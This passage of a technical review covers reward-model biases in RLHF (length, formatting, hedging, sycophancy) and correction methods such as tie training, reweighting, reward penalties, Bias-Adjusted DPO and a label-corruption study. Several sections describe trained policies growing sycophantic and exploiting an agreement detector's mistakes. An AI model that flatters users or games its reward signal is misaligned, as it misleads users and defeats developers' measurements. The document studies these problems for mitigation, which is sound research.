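| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 84.0% |

On hotels, 500 selected ties recovered most of the benefit of the full pool. On emojis with the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties raised accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for random ties. The selection rule that needs less computation did about as well as influence-based selection on hotels and better on emojis. These results are averages over three runs. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same advantage on hotels, although even the full pool raised its accuracy to only about 82% when the attributes were reversed.

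The uninformative columns are the safer test, because a model that had learned to prefer hotels with *worse* attributes would do well when the correlation is reversed but gain nothing when the attributes are random.

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy where the shortcut works. On pairs like those in training, using the full pool lowered accuracy on the emoji task from 96.1% to 92.6%, though there was no such loss for hotels.

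The fourth step matters if developers discover a bias only after training. With only 100 ties, continuing to train the biased model helped more than starting fresh, but with the full pool it reached 80.2% accuracy on reversed hotels, compared with 95.3% for a fresh start. The continued model's scores also became slightly more sensitive to the irrelevant attributes, even though its accuracy improved.

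### Counterfactual pairs

The altered hotels and the responses stripped of emojis are counterfactual pairs, in which a program changes one property of a text and leaves the rest unchanged. Length is harder to change this way because cutting words usually cuts content. A developer could have a language model restate a response in half the words and keep only the rewrites that preserve every claim. Moya, Matlia and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Kim, Oh and Lee that applies counterfactual augmentation to length bias. They note that it keeps many of the added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

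Counterfactual rewriting can also produce ordinary pairs with a definite winner. Suppose the chosen response is 40 words longer than the rejected one. The developer rewrites both so that the chosen one is 40 words shorter, keeps the label, and trains on both versions of the pair. Doing this throughout the dataset brings the winners' average lead in length to zero and removes the association between length and quality. In the example with ρ = 0.5 and no ties, the weight on length would fall from 0.27 to 0 and the weight on quality would rise to 0.40. Equalising wins by discarding pairs removes the lead but leaves most of the association, so it can turn the weight on length negative.

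The copies keep the annotators' original choices, including those where annotators preferred a longer response to a better one. These labels now train the reward model to prefer the worse response even when it is shorter. They add noise to what the model learns about quality, but they no longer favour length.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Both kinds of counterfactual pair require the developer to name the unwanted property. If the developer suspects several properties, such as length, tone and formatting, Moya and colleagues suggest making ties that vary each of them. For a bias that nobody has identified, they point to pairs built across prompts.

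RRM, a method for training robust reward models that Tianqi Liu and others published in 2025, takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For the question about stale bread, the pair might be a long, neatly formatted answer about tax returns and a two-line answer about football. Neither helps, so the reward model should score them equally. Any general bonus for length, headings or a warm tone makes their scores differ, and the tie label penalizes that difference without anyone having to list these features. RRM uses soft labels for these neutral pairs, whereas Moya and colleagues use coin flips, but the expected loss is the same if the soft label is one half.

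The two borrowed answers also differ in good qualities. If the tax answer is clear and the football answer is muddled, the tie also lowers the weight on clarity. Moya, Matlia and colleagues say their theory excludes such pairs for this reason, and they did not test them.

Borrowed responses have two further weaknesses. A network that takes the prompt as input could learn to ignore length only when a response is off topic, which would fit the ties but leave the length bias intact for on-topic responses. These ties can also do little about sycophancy, because an answer about football neither agrees nor disagrees with what the user believes about bread. A better tie for reducing sycophancy would use a question on which two positions are equally defensible and pair two equally good responses, one arguing for the user's view and the other against it.

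### Reweighting the pairs already collected

Developers can also leave the pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, using a public dataset of preference pairs. They aimed to reduce the model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses.

They specified the goal with RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares correct and incorrect responses written in plain and elaborate styles. The correct response is more elaborate in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard. A model that rewards elaborate style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

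They then estimated how extra weight on each training pair would change the loss on each split. The estimate, called a susceptibility, comes from sampling many slightly different settings of the trained model's weights and recording the losses at each:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If the loss on a pair and the loss on Hard tend to rise and fall together across these samples, giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on Hard. Using one susceptibility for each pair and split, they solved for the weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it on the reweighted data. A second version set separate targets for five subject categories within each split.

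| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The first version gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. The difference between the two splits, a rough measure of reliance on style, fell from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal, where style can't help, fell by 1.5 points, so the model became less biased without becoming a better judge of content. The second version improved slightly overall on RM-Bench but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. That loss deserves some weight because the reweighting targets came from RM-Bench.

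This approach lets developers see which pairs gained or lost weight. The first version did much worse on safety questions that the model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The weights also worked without recalculation on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that they reflect properties of the data as well as of the model used to compute them.

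Reweighting can't add comparisons that the dataset lacks, so when the better response is rarely the shorter one, it relies heavily on a few labels. Suppose the better response is shorter in 500 of 10,000 pairs. Giving those 500 pairs as much total weight as the other 9,500 leaves about as much statistical information as 1,900 equally weighted pairs, and each labeling mistake among the 500 counts 19 times as much as one among the rest.

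### Deciding that two responses are equal

Tie training depends on someone's decision that two responses are equally good, and that decision can contain the bias the ties are meant to remove. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden, so developers have to estimate it from noisy human feedback or imperfect reward models. They argue that ties needn't be exact, as long as differences in quality are small compared with the spurious differences. They tested this with near-ties in which the mean squared difference was 0.1 on causal features and 5 on spurious ones. If the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated and half the data are such near-ties, then by the formula the weight on quality falls by about 9% and the spurious weight by about 83%.

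Random errors in judging ties make the tied responses unequal in no particular direction, but a shared bias skews them all the same way. Suppose the people who judge the ties overrate the longer response by 0.3. When they call a pair equal, the longer response is really 0.3 worse. To score that pair equally, the reward model has to give length a bonus of 0.3, so adding more of these ties pushes the weight on length towards 0.3 rather than zero.

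Ties can help only if whoever judges them is less biased than the annotators who supplied the ordinary labels. Developers can arrange this by having a small number of ties judged more carefully, for example by checking every claim or asking specialists. If ordinary annotators overrate length by 0.5 and careful judges by 0.1, the ties can reduce that bias by up to 0.4. They don't help when a confident but mistaken argument fools both groups equally.

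Selecting ties by their score gap makes mislabelled ties more harmful, because a large gap may reflect a real difference between the responses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate ties are not really ties, and the model scores the better response in them higher by about 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the genuine ties, the gaps average zero with the same standard deviation. The 100 largest gaps will then include about 43 of the false ties, whereas a random 100 would include about 5. Moya, Matlia and colleagues avoided this problem by generating ties that were equal by construction. Anyone who selects from human-judged ties should probably have the top candidates checked again before training on them.

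A developer who generates ties with a program still makes a judgment about quality, because they have to decide in advance that the altered property never matters. That assumption is safe for a hotel's street number but often unsafe for length. A user who asks for a detailed explanation has a good reason to prefer the longer response, and ties that treat a full answer and a summary as equal would train the reward model to ignore the request. Equalising wins by length has the same effect. If the longer response wins 80% of comparisons on prompts that ask for detail, balancing those prompts subtracts 1.39 from its log-odds of winning and cancels the preference.

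Developers can limit this damage by adding length ties only for prompts where extra length serves no purpose. This works fully only if the reward model learns when length is wanted. If it gives length the same weight for every prompt, ties on short factual questions will also lower its scores for the detailed answers that other users requested.

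## Correcting the reward

Developers can also leave the training pairs unchanged and correct the reward, either after fitting it or by changing how they fit it. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must have in advance: a way to measure the unwanted property, examples of it, or a list of everything the reward should count.

### Subtracting a penalty

If a program can measure the property in a response, the developer can subtract it from the reward:

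r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · g(x, y).

Here g is the property, such as length in hundreds of tokens, and λ is the size of the penalty. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection can use the corrected reward without any other change.

Choosing λ is the hard part. One approach is to regress the reward on the property over a sample of responses and subtract the fitted slope times the property. Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.3 times length, where quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing on length alone gives a slope of 0.8, because longer responses also tend to be better. Subtracting 0.8 times length leaves quality minus 0.5 times length, which is biased against longer responses. A regression that included an accurate measure of quality would give the right slope of 0.3.

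Lamparth and colleagues point out that a correction can also change the size of the score gaps, so developers may have to retune β afterwards.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On a prompt where the user states a false belief, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses and over its other responses. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ) and leaves m₀ unchanged. The odds therefore stay where they started if e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀, which gives

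λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)).

The maximum with zero sets the penalty to zero on prompts where training already reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy.

For example, suppose half of the agreeing responses have a reward of 1 and the other half 0, while every correction has a reward of 0.2. With β = 5, m₁ is (e⁵ + 1)/2 = 74.7 and m₀ is e¹ = 2.72, so λ* = (1/5) · log(27.5) = 0.66. If the base policy agrees half the time, training without a penalty raises that share to 96%, while adding the penalty λ* keeps it at 50%. Subtracting only the mean reward gap of 0.3 would still let the share rise to 86%, because training gives most of its weight to the highest-scoring responses. The right penalty also depends on β, and would be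 0.42 with β = 1.

This penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove the annotators' bias. In the earlier example, that bias halved the reward advantage of correcting the user. Training still reduced agreement, so the formula would apply no penalty, even though unbiased labels would have reduced agreement much further.

Computing λ* for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

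Either version requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to have a detector for agreement. The detector could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe, which detects agreement from a model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs, that neutrality can be hard to tell from mild endorsement, and that the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even if the mistakes are random and the detector in the example misses only one agreeing response in ten, training raises agreement from 50% to 78%, and the detector then misses about three quarters of the agreeing responses.

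Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Their result supports penalties in general, but it doesn't show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Length corrections in DPO and in reward models

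DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the penalty has to enter the loss. If the goal is a high reward minus α for every token, the derivation of DPO in the first section gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + α · length(y) + c(x).

R-DPO, which Park and others introduced in 2024, penalizes length by adding the term α · (length of chosen − length of rejected) inside the logistic function of the loss. When the longer response is chosen, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy changes less.

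*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested two length corrections, R-DPO and SamPO, on MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. The table gives the average length in tokens of the trained models' answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO added to the small model's answers and 89% of what it added to the larger model's, whereas SamPO removed none. These R-DPO results used α = 0.005. At the published value of 0.02, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens.

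Ferrara and colleagues argue that R-DPO also overcorrected at the lower setting. The policy's implied reward was 4 points less accurate at predicting annotators' choices on held-out pairs that differed clearly in length than on other held-out pairs, which they interpret as a new preference for short responses. This is weak evidence of overcorrection, because an unbiased reward could produce the same gap. Suppose the better response leads by 1 in log-odds and annotators add 1 for the longer response. A reward that ignores length predicts their choice 73% of the time when the lengths match, but only 69% when they differ and either response is equally likely to be longer.

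An earlier method, ODIN (Lichang Chen and others, 2024), separates quality from length within the reward model. It trains one output, or head, for each and discards the length head before training the policy. This does not settle which head should get credit for thoroughness, which makes an answer both better and longer.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Sometimes it is easier to give examples of a property than to measure it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use such examples to locate the property inside a trained reward model, in a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. For length, the steps are:

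1. Collect pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one concise and one verbose.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its last hidden layer, a list of numbers h, at the end of each answer.
3. Subtract the average h of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
4. For every new response, replace h with h − (p·h)p before computing the score.

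If the score is a linear function w·h, the last step subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from it. This is also a penalty, but it is proportional to the model's internal representation of length instead of a token count, and the method needs no retraining.

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models on concise and verbose answers to school mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged 171 words in the concise version and 477 in the verbose one. The oldest model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones favoured concise answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Removing the length direction reduced both biases.

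The correction also worked when the reward models selected among 64 candidate answers. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. The accuracy of the selected mathematics answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Results for two other biases were more mixed:

- **Penalizing uncertainty.** The reward models scored hedged answers too low, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. Removing a "hedging" direction reduced this effect in all five. A related correction for stated confidence doubled one model's correlation between preferred confidence and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. At the same strength, it cut another's from 0.35 to 0.13.
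- **Favouring an answer because of its place in a list of options.** This is a property of the text, unlike an annotator's slot preference. The correction clearly reduced it in three of the five models.

Sycophancy persisted, with the reward models preferring the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced these errors but had drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. Shapira and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it applies only to false beliefs, whereas a single agreement direction doesn't depend on whether the user is correct. The reward models also had weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues consider these too entangled with content for a simple linear correction.

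Applying the length, option-order and hedging corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the corrected accuracy no worse than the original, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the spread among the five leading reward models.

### Training on a representation without the bias

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) remove the unwanted information before fitting the reward. They assume that a set of hidden factors generates each text and that the developer has a label S for the unwanted property, such as whether a response contains a certain phrase. Their method learns a numerical representation in two parts, one of which must be statistically independent of S. The reward model receives only the independent part.

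They prove that this part can recover exactly the information in the factors that are independent of S. The main condition is that the probability of every event involving the other factors differs between at least two values of S. The developer doesn't have to know what the factors are.

The guarantee does not prevent the method from discarding a real component of quality along with the bias. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of S, so it falls outside the part of the answer that the reward model uses.

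A second theorem uses several annotators whose rewards depend on different sets of factors, and it needs no label for the bias. It identifies the factors that all the annotators share. These are the right factors only if every annotator responds to everything that matters and no unwanted factor influences them all. A preference for length that every annotator shares would therefore count as quality.

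Ng and colleagues tested the first version, CARD, on an artificial form of sycophancy. They added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred responses, then made the phrase less informative in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model built on the same small language model. In a similar test with product reviews, the figures were 60% and 31%. These are clear improvements, but 63% is still low, and a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than agreement in natural text.

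Ye and colleagues take a related approach, PRISM, which learns features that stay the same when any of several shortcuts changes. They report that it improves accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and that policies trained afterwards rely less on shortcuts.

### Restricting the reward to named criteria

A developer who doesn't know which biases the labels contain can instead specify everything that may affect the reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document describing how they should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

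r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉.

The weights were estimated from response rankings by AI annotators, which were asked to follow the constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy was positive when Gemma 3 12B was the annotator. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Instructions alone therefore didn't reliably keep this bias out of the labels. A developer could see this weight and change it, whereas an ordinary reward model would have spread the same preference across millions of parameters.

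One correction is to constrain the signs of the reward weights, so that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. If sycophancy would otherwise get a positive weight, the constraint typically sets that weight to zero. But the fit can shift weight to correlated criteria. Suppose sycophancy and warmth have a correlation of 0.5, and an unconstrained fit gives each a weight of 0.27. By the small-gap formula used earlier, fixing sycophancy's weight at zero raises the weight on warmth to 0.40. Because warm responses are more often sycophantic, weak optimization would still push the policy towards sycophancy about half as hard as before.

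Gaebler and colleagues set a negative weight by hand for their main sycophancy result. For each prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned the policy on those responses. They then asked the policy to rate the same text twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. More negative weights reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on a type of text not in the training data. They describe the results with sign constraints as qualitatively similar.

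The criteria can also block a bias by leaving out the information needed to learn it. In a job recommendation task, Gaebler and colleagues flipped some labels to favour occupations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, while those trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion measured whether the policy treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited. A bias could still enter through criteria that correlate with it.

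This method needs a judge to score every response on dozens of criteria. The sycophancy criterion takes more work, because the judge has to compare the response with new responses to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion. The experiments only used the reward to select from fixed sets of responses, so they don't show how well it would work under reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to produce responses that the judge scores wrongly.

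### Modelling the annotators' bias in the loss

An order term can separate a position effect from the reward during fitting. Ferrara and colleagues' Bias-Adjusted DPO does something similar for a property of the text. Let δ be 1 if a response has the property and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the log-odds that an annotator adds because of it. The loss becomes

−log σ( implied reward gap + θ · (δ_chosen − δ_rejected) ).

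Training adjusts the policy and θ together, and the developer then discards θ. When both responses have the property or both lack it, the extra term is zero and the pair trains the policy as in ordinary DPO. If the annotators are identified, each can have a separate θ.

The policy can represent a text property, but not a slot. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the property, and subtracting c from every θ, leaves all predicted choices unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if enough annotators judge the same pairs, the votes determine how annotators' biases differ but not the bias they share, which could equally well be a real difference in quality.

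In experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, the training process determined how the shared preference was split between θ and the policy. θ started at zero and the policy started from its reference version. Most of the preference went into θ, so the policy stayed close to its original rate of using the property. They recommend treating this rate as a choice, and a developer can set a different target.

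If longer answers are better by 0.2 and annotators overrate them by another 0.3, this procedure can put the whole 0.5 into θ and remove the justified preference along with the bias. The method also assumes that the developer has identified the property, can compute it from the text, and has modelled its effect in a form that fits the annotators' behaviour. A single θ can't represent annotators who favour length in explanations but not in summaries.

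To test Bias-Adjusted DPO with a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With Bias-Adjusted DPO, the probability ended at 54% to 55%. Across two name biases and two models, the adjustment removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO produced. Recording only one of the two biases left the other in the policy and only partly corrected the recorded one.

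On the real MultiPref judgments, the method removed 45% to 51% of the length that DPO added to responses, and it moved the model no further from its starting point than DPO did. It is unclear whether this is the right amount to remove, because nobody knows how much of the extra length was useful.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Correcting one bias can increase another, even if the correction leaves every other weight in the reward unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

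Suppose length and expressed confidence follow a normal distribution among the base policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is 0.3 times length plus 0.2 times confidence. Under the closed form for the trained policy, each property's average changes by β times its covariance with the reward. The table uses β = 5 and compares this reward with a version without length.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
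|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Original | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | Length removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | Original | +2.0 | +1.75 |
| +0.5 | Length removed | +0.5 | +1.0 |

In the first two rows, longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats. The reward for length therefore offset most of the reward for confidence, and removing the length reward makes the rise in confidence four times as large. If longer responses tend to be more confident instead, the same correction makes the policy less confident than it would be without the correction.

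The reward model is the same for both base policies, so its score on a fixed set of test responses can't show which result to expect. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four base policies for which the same correction gives identical results on a fixed test set, even if the testers know each response's true quality. After training, one policy improves without side effects, one improves but acquires another bias, one acquires another bias without improving, and one gets worse because of overcorrection.

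In the RLHF experiment on a small Llama model mentioned earlier, they also produced a substitution in practice. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
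| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. RLHF without the penalty had not changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score low. At the strongest setting, the penalty for a ten-token caveat is 0.8 points. This probably explains the rise in confidence, but that rise is small next to the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but can't establish how often.

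Ferrara and colleagues found a similar effect with R-DPO. At the strength that cut answers to 138 tokens, the rate of Markdown formatting was 70%, against 62% under ordinary DPO. Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people who had described their own bad behaviour and found that the answers endorsing it were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement in such cases.

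In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, harmfulness stayed fairly stable when the weight on political lean changed. Substitution may have been limited because the experiments used separate criteria for many behaviours, or because selecting from fixed responses puts less pressure on the reward.

### Length corrections that ignore the prompt

A length correction fitted to all prompts together can go wrong because some prompts need longer answers than others. Suppose answers to simple questions average 100 words and a reward of 0, while answers to complex ones average 500 words and a reward of 2. Within each group, length has no effect on the reward, but a regression across both groups still gives a slope of about 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting this length effect makes a 600-word answer to a complex question score about 0.5 lower than an equally good 500-word answer. The difference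 in average reward between the groups needed no correction, because it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of failure in a method by Huang and others, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within individual prompts, however, it made the four newer models favour shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length effect. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before.

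They tested both this method and Fein and colleagues' by using each to select the best of many responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original value in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' correction still improved results for four of the five reward models. The two papers share several authors, so the test was not independent.

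These results show that a correction can look successful overall but fail within prompts. They don't directly compare prompts that call for detail with prompts that don't, which would be the best test of whether a correction penalizes useful length.

### Comparing the methods

The measured effects come from different models and tests, so the table shows what each method has achieved, not which is strongest.

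| Method | What the developer needs | Effect | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in RLHF | A token count and a penalty size | Cut answers from 204 to 170 tokens | TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points |
| Agreement penalty | Prompts with known false beliefs and an agreement detector | In theory, stops agreement from rising | Detector errors, and no test in full training |
| R-DPO | A token count and a penalty size | Removed 77–89% of DPO's lengthening | Collapsed answers at a higher setting |
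| Separate quality and length heads | A measure of length | Discards the length score before policy training | A new reward model, and unclear credit for thoroughness |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Contrasting examples | Cut the reward–length correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 | No retraining, but sycophancy remained |
| CARD | A label for the unwanted property | Raised worst-case accuracy from 47% to 63% | A new encoder and reward model, and possible loss of useful information |
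| Named criteria | A full list of criteria, with signs or weights | Reduced the influence of users' opinions on ratings | Many AI judgments per response |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO | A property that a program can compute | Removed 81–95% of planted biases and about half of real lengthening | Little extra computation, but may remove a deserved preference |

For a simple bias such as length, mechanistic reward shaping is a sensible first choice if a reward model already exists, because it needs few resources and a developer can undo it. Bias-Adjusted DPO is the equivalent choice for DPO. Correcting sycophancy requires a method that accounts for whether the user is right or how the answer would change without the user's opinion. The agreement penalty and the named criteria both do this, but neither has yet been fully tested under reinforcement learning.

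## Testing the reward model and the trained model

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of new pairs in which it scores the annotators' chosen response higher. The held-out labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels and carry the same biases, so successfully correcting for those biases can lower this accuracy.

### Why accuracy can fall after a repair

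Suppose one response in each pair is better by 0.3, annotators add 0.5 for the longer response, and the better response is the longer one half of the time. A reward model with the annotators' length bias always scores the longer response higher, and it matches their choices 62% of the time. A corrected model that always scores the better response higher matches them only 57% of the time. The correction therefore lowers agreement with annotators by five points, even though it raises the share of pairs in which the model favours the better response from half to all.

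In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset of human choices in which the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. A model could therefore do better than chance by always picking the longer response, so they report accuracy separately for pairs where annotators chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Their length correction lowered accuracy in the first group, raised it in the second and slightly reduced it overall. The same split works for any property a program can count, such as paragraph breaks, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses as one of its measures of style.

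Accuracy for each group is more informative than a single overall figure, but an unbiased model won't necessarily score equally on both. In the example above, the biased model is right on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, while the corrected model is right on 56% and 59%.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the correction has damaged the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the strength of a correction applied during training. A moderate correction greatly reduced the measured bias and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. A much stronger correction brought the bias to its lowest level but sharply lowered accuracy, because the model no longer learned the real preferences properly.

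### The label-corruption study

Accuracy can also stay almost the same while the reward gets worse. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, began by testing whether people notice when software reverses their choices. Fifty annotators compared pairs of responses. In 200 trials, they next saw the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, with a request to justify it. They did not object in 91% of these trials.

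Wu then measured how reversed labels affect Bradley–Terry reward models. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, leaving the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu trained two reward models several times at every setting, one based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

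The study measured the reward signal as the average score gap between chosen and rejected test responses. According to a fitted curve, DeBERTa's gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 33% were. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

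The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Reversing a random share s of labels multiplies small gaps between fitted scores by 1 − 2s, so reversing 25% of labels halves them. A gap of 3 is halved when about 15% are reversed. Accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, and with unlimited data that stays the same until half of the labels are reversed.

Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged is fair at 10% corruption but less so at 30%, where DeBERTa lost about a quarter of its advantage over random guessing.

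Shrinkage alone would matter little, since a larger β can offset it, but the rankings also changed. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, though most of the resulting gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption, even though the errors were random and didn't favor longer or shorter responses.

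Errors in close comparisons did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. An annotator's preference for one slot also affects close pairs most, although it makes their labels less informative instead of reversing them all.

To test the effect on selection, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts with another model, Gemma-3n-E4B. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 candidates, and the reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selections. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% it was effectively zero. Even at 50%, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

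The clean model learned from ordinary human labels, including their biases, so this check measures agreement with that model rather than true quality. Wu also didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. The study is still good evidence that a small change in accuracy can accompany a large change in the reward.

### Pairs that differ in one property

A more direct test is to score counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the suspected property. If a language model makes the change, it may also smooth the wording or correct an error. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduce this problem by asking a model to add the property to a response and then remove it from the result. They compare these two rewrites with each other because both contain the side effects of rewriting.

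The size of the score gap matters as well as its direction. Two reward models might both score the longer version higher in every pair, one by 0.01 and the other by 1. With β = 5, the first multiplies the odds of a longer response by 1.05 and the second by about 150.

A correction may change the scale of all the scores, so developers also need a reference score gap, which they can get from pairs that differ only in correctness. A few pairs should come from prompts that ask for detail, where a preference for the fuller response is justified.

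### Audits of released reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection, along with three AI judges. For each of five properties, they made pairs for 100 questions and took the majority of three human choices on each pair. The table gives the reward models' results.

| Property added to the response | How often reward models preferred it | Disagreement with the human majority |
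|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About 13% |
| Redundant length | 60.1% | Substantial |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 41% |
| Jargon | Much more often than people | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Much more often than people | Over 50% |

List formatting had the highest preference rate and the lowest disagreement, because people liked the lists too. A high preference rate therefore doesn't establish a bias without a comparison. Across the five properties, the average correlation between having more of the property and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for humans.

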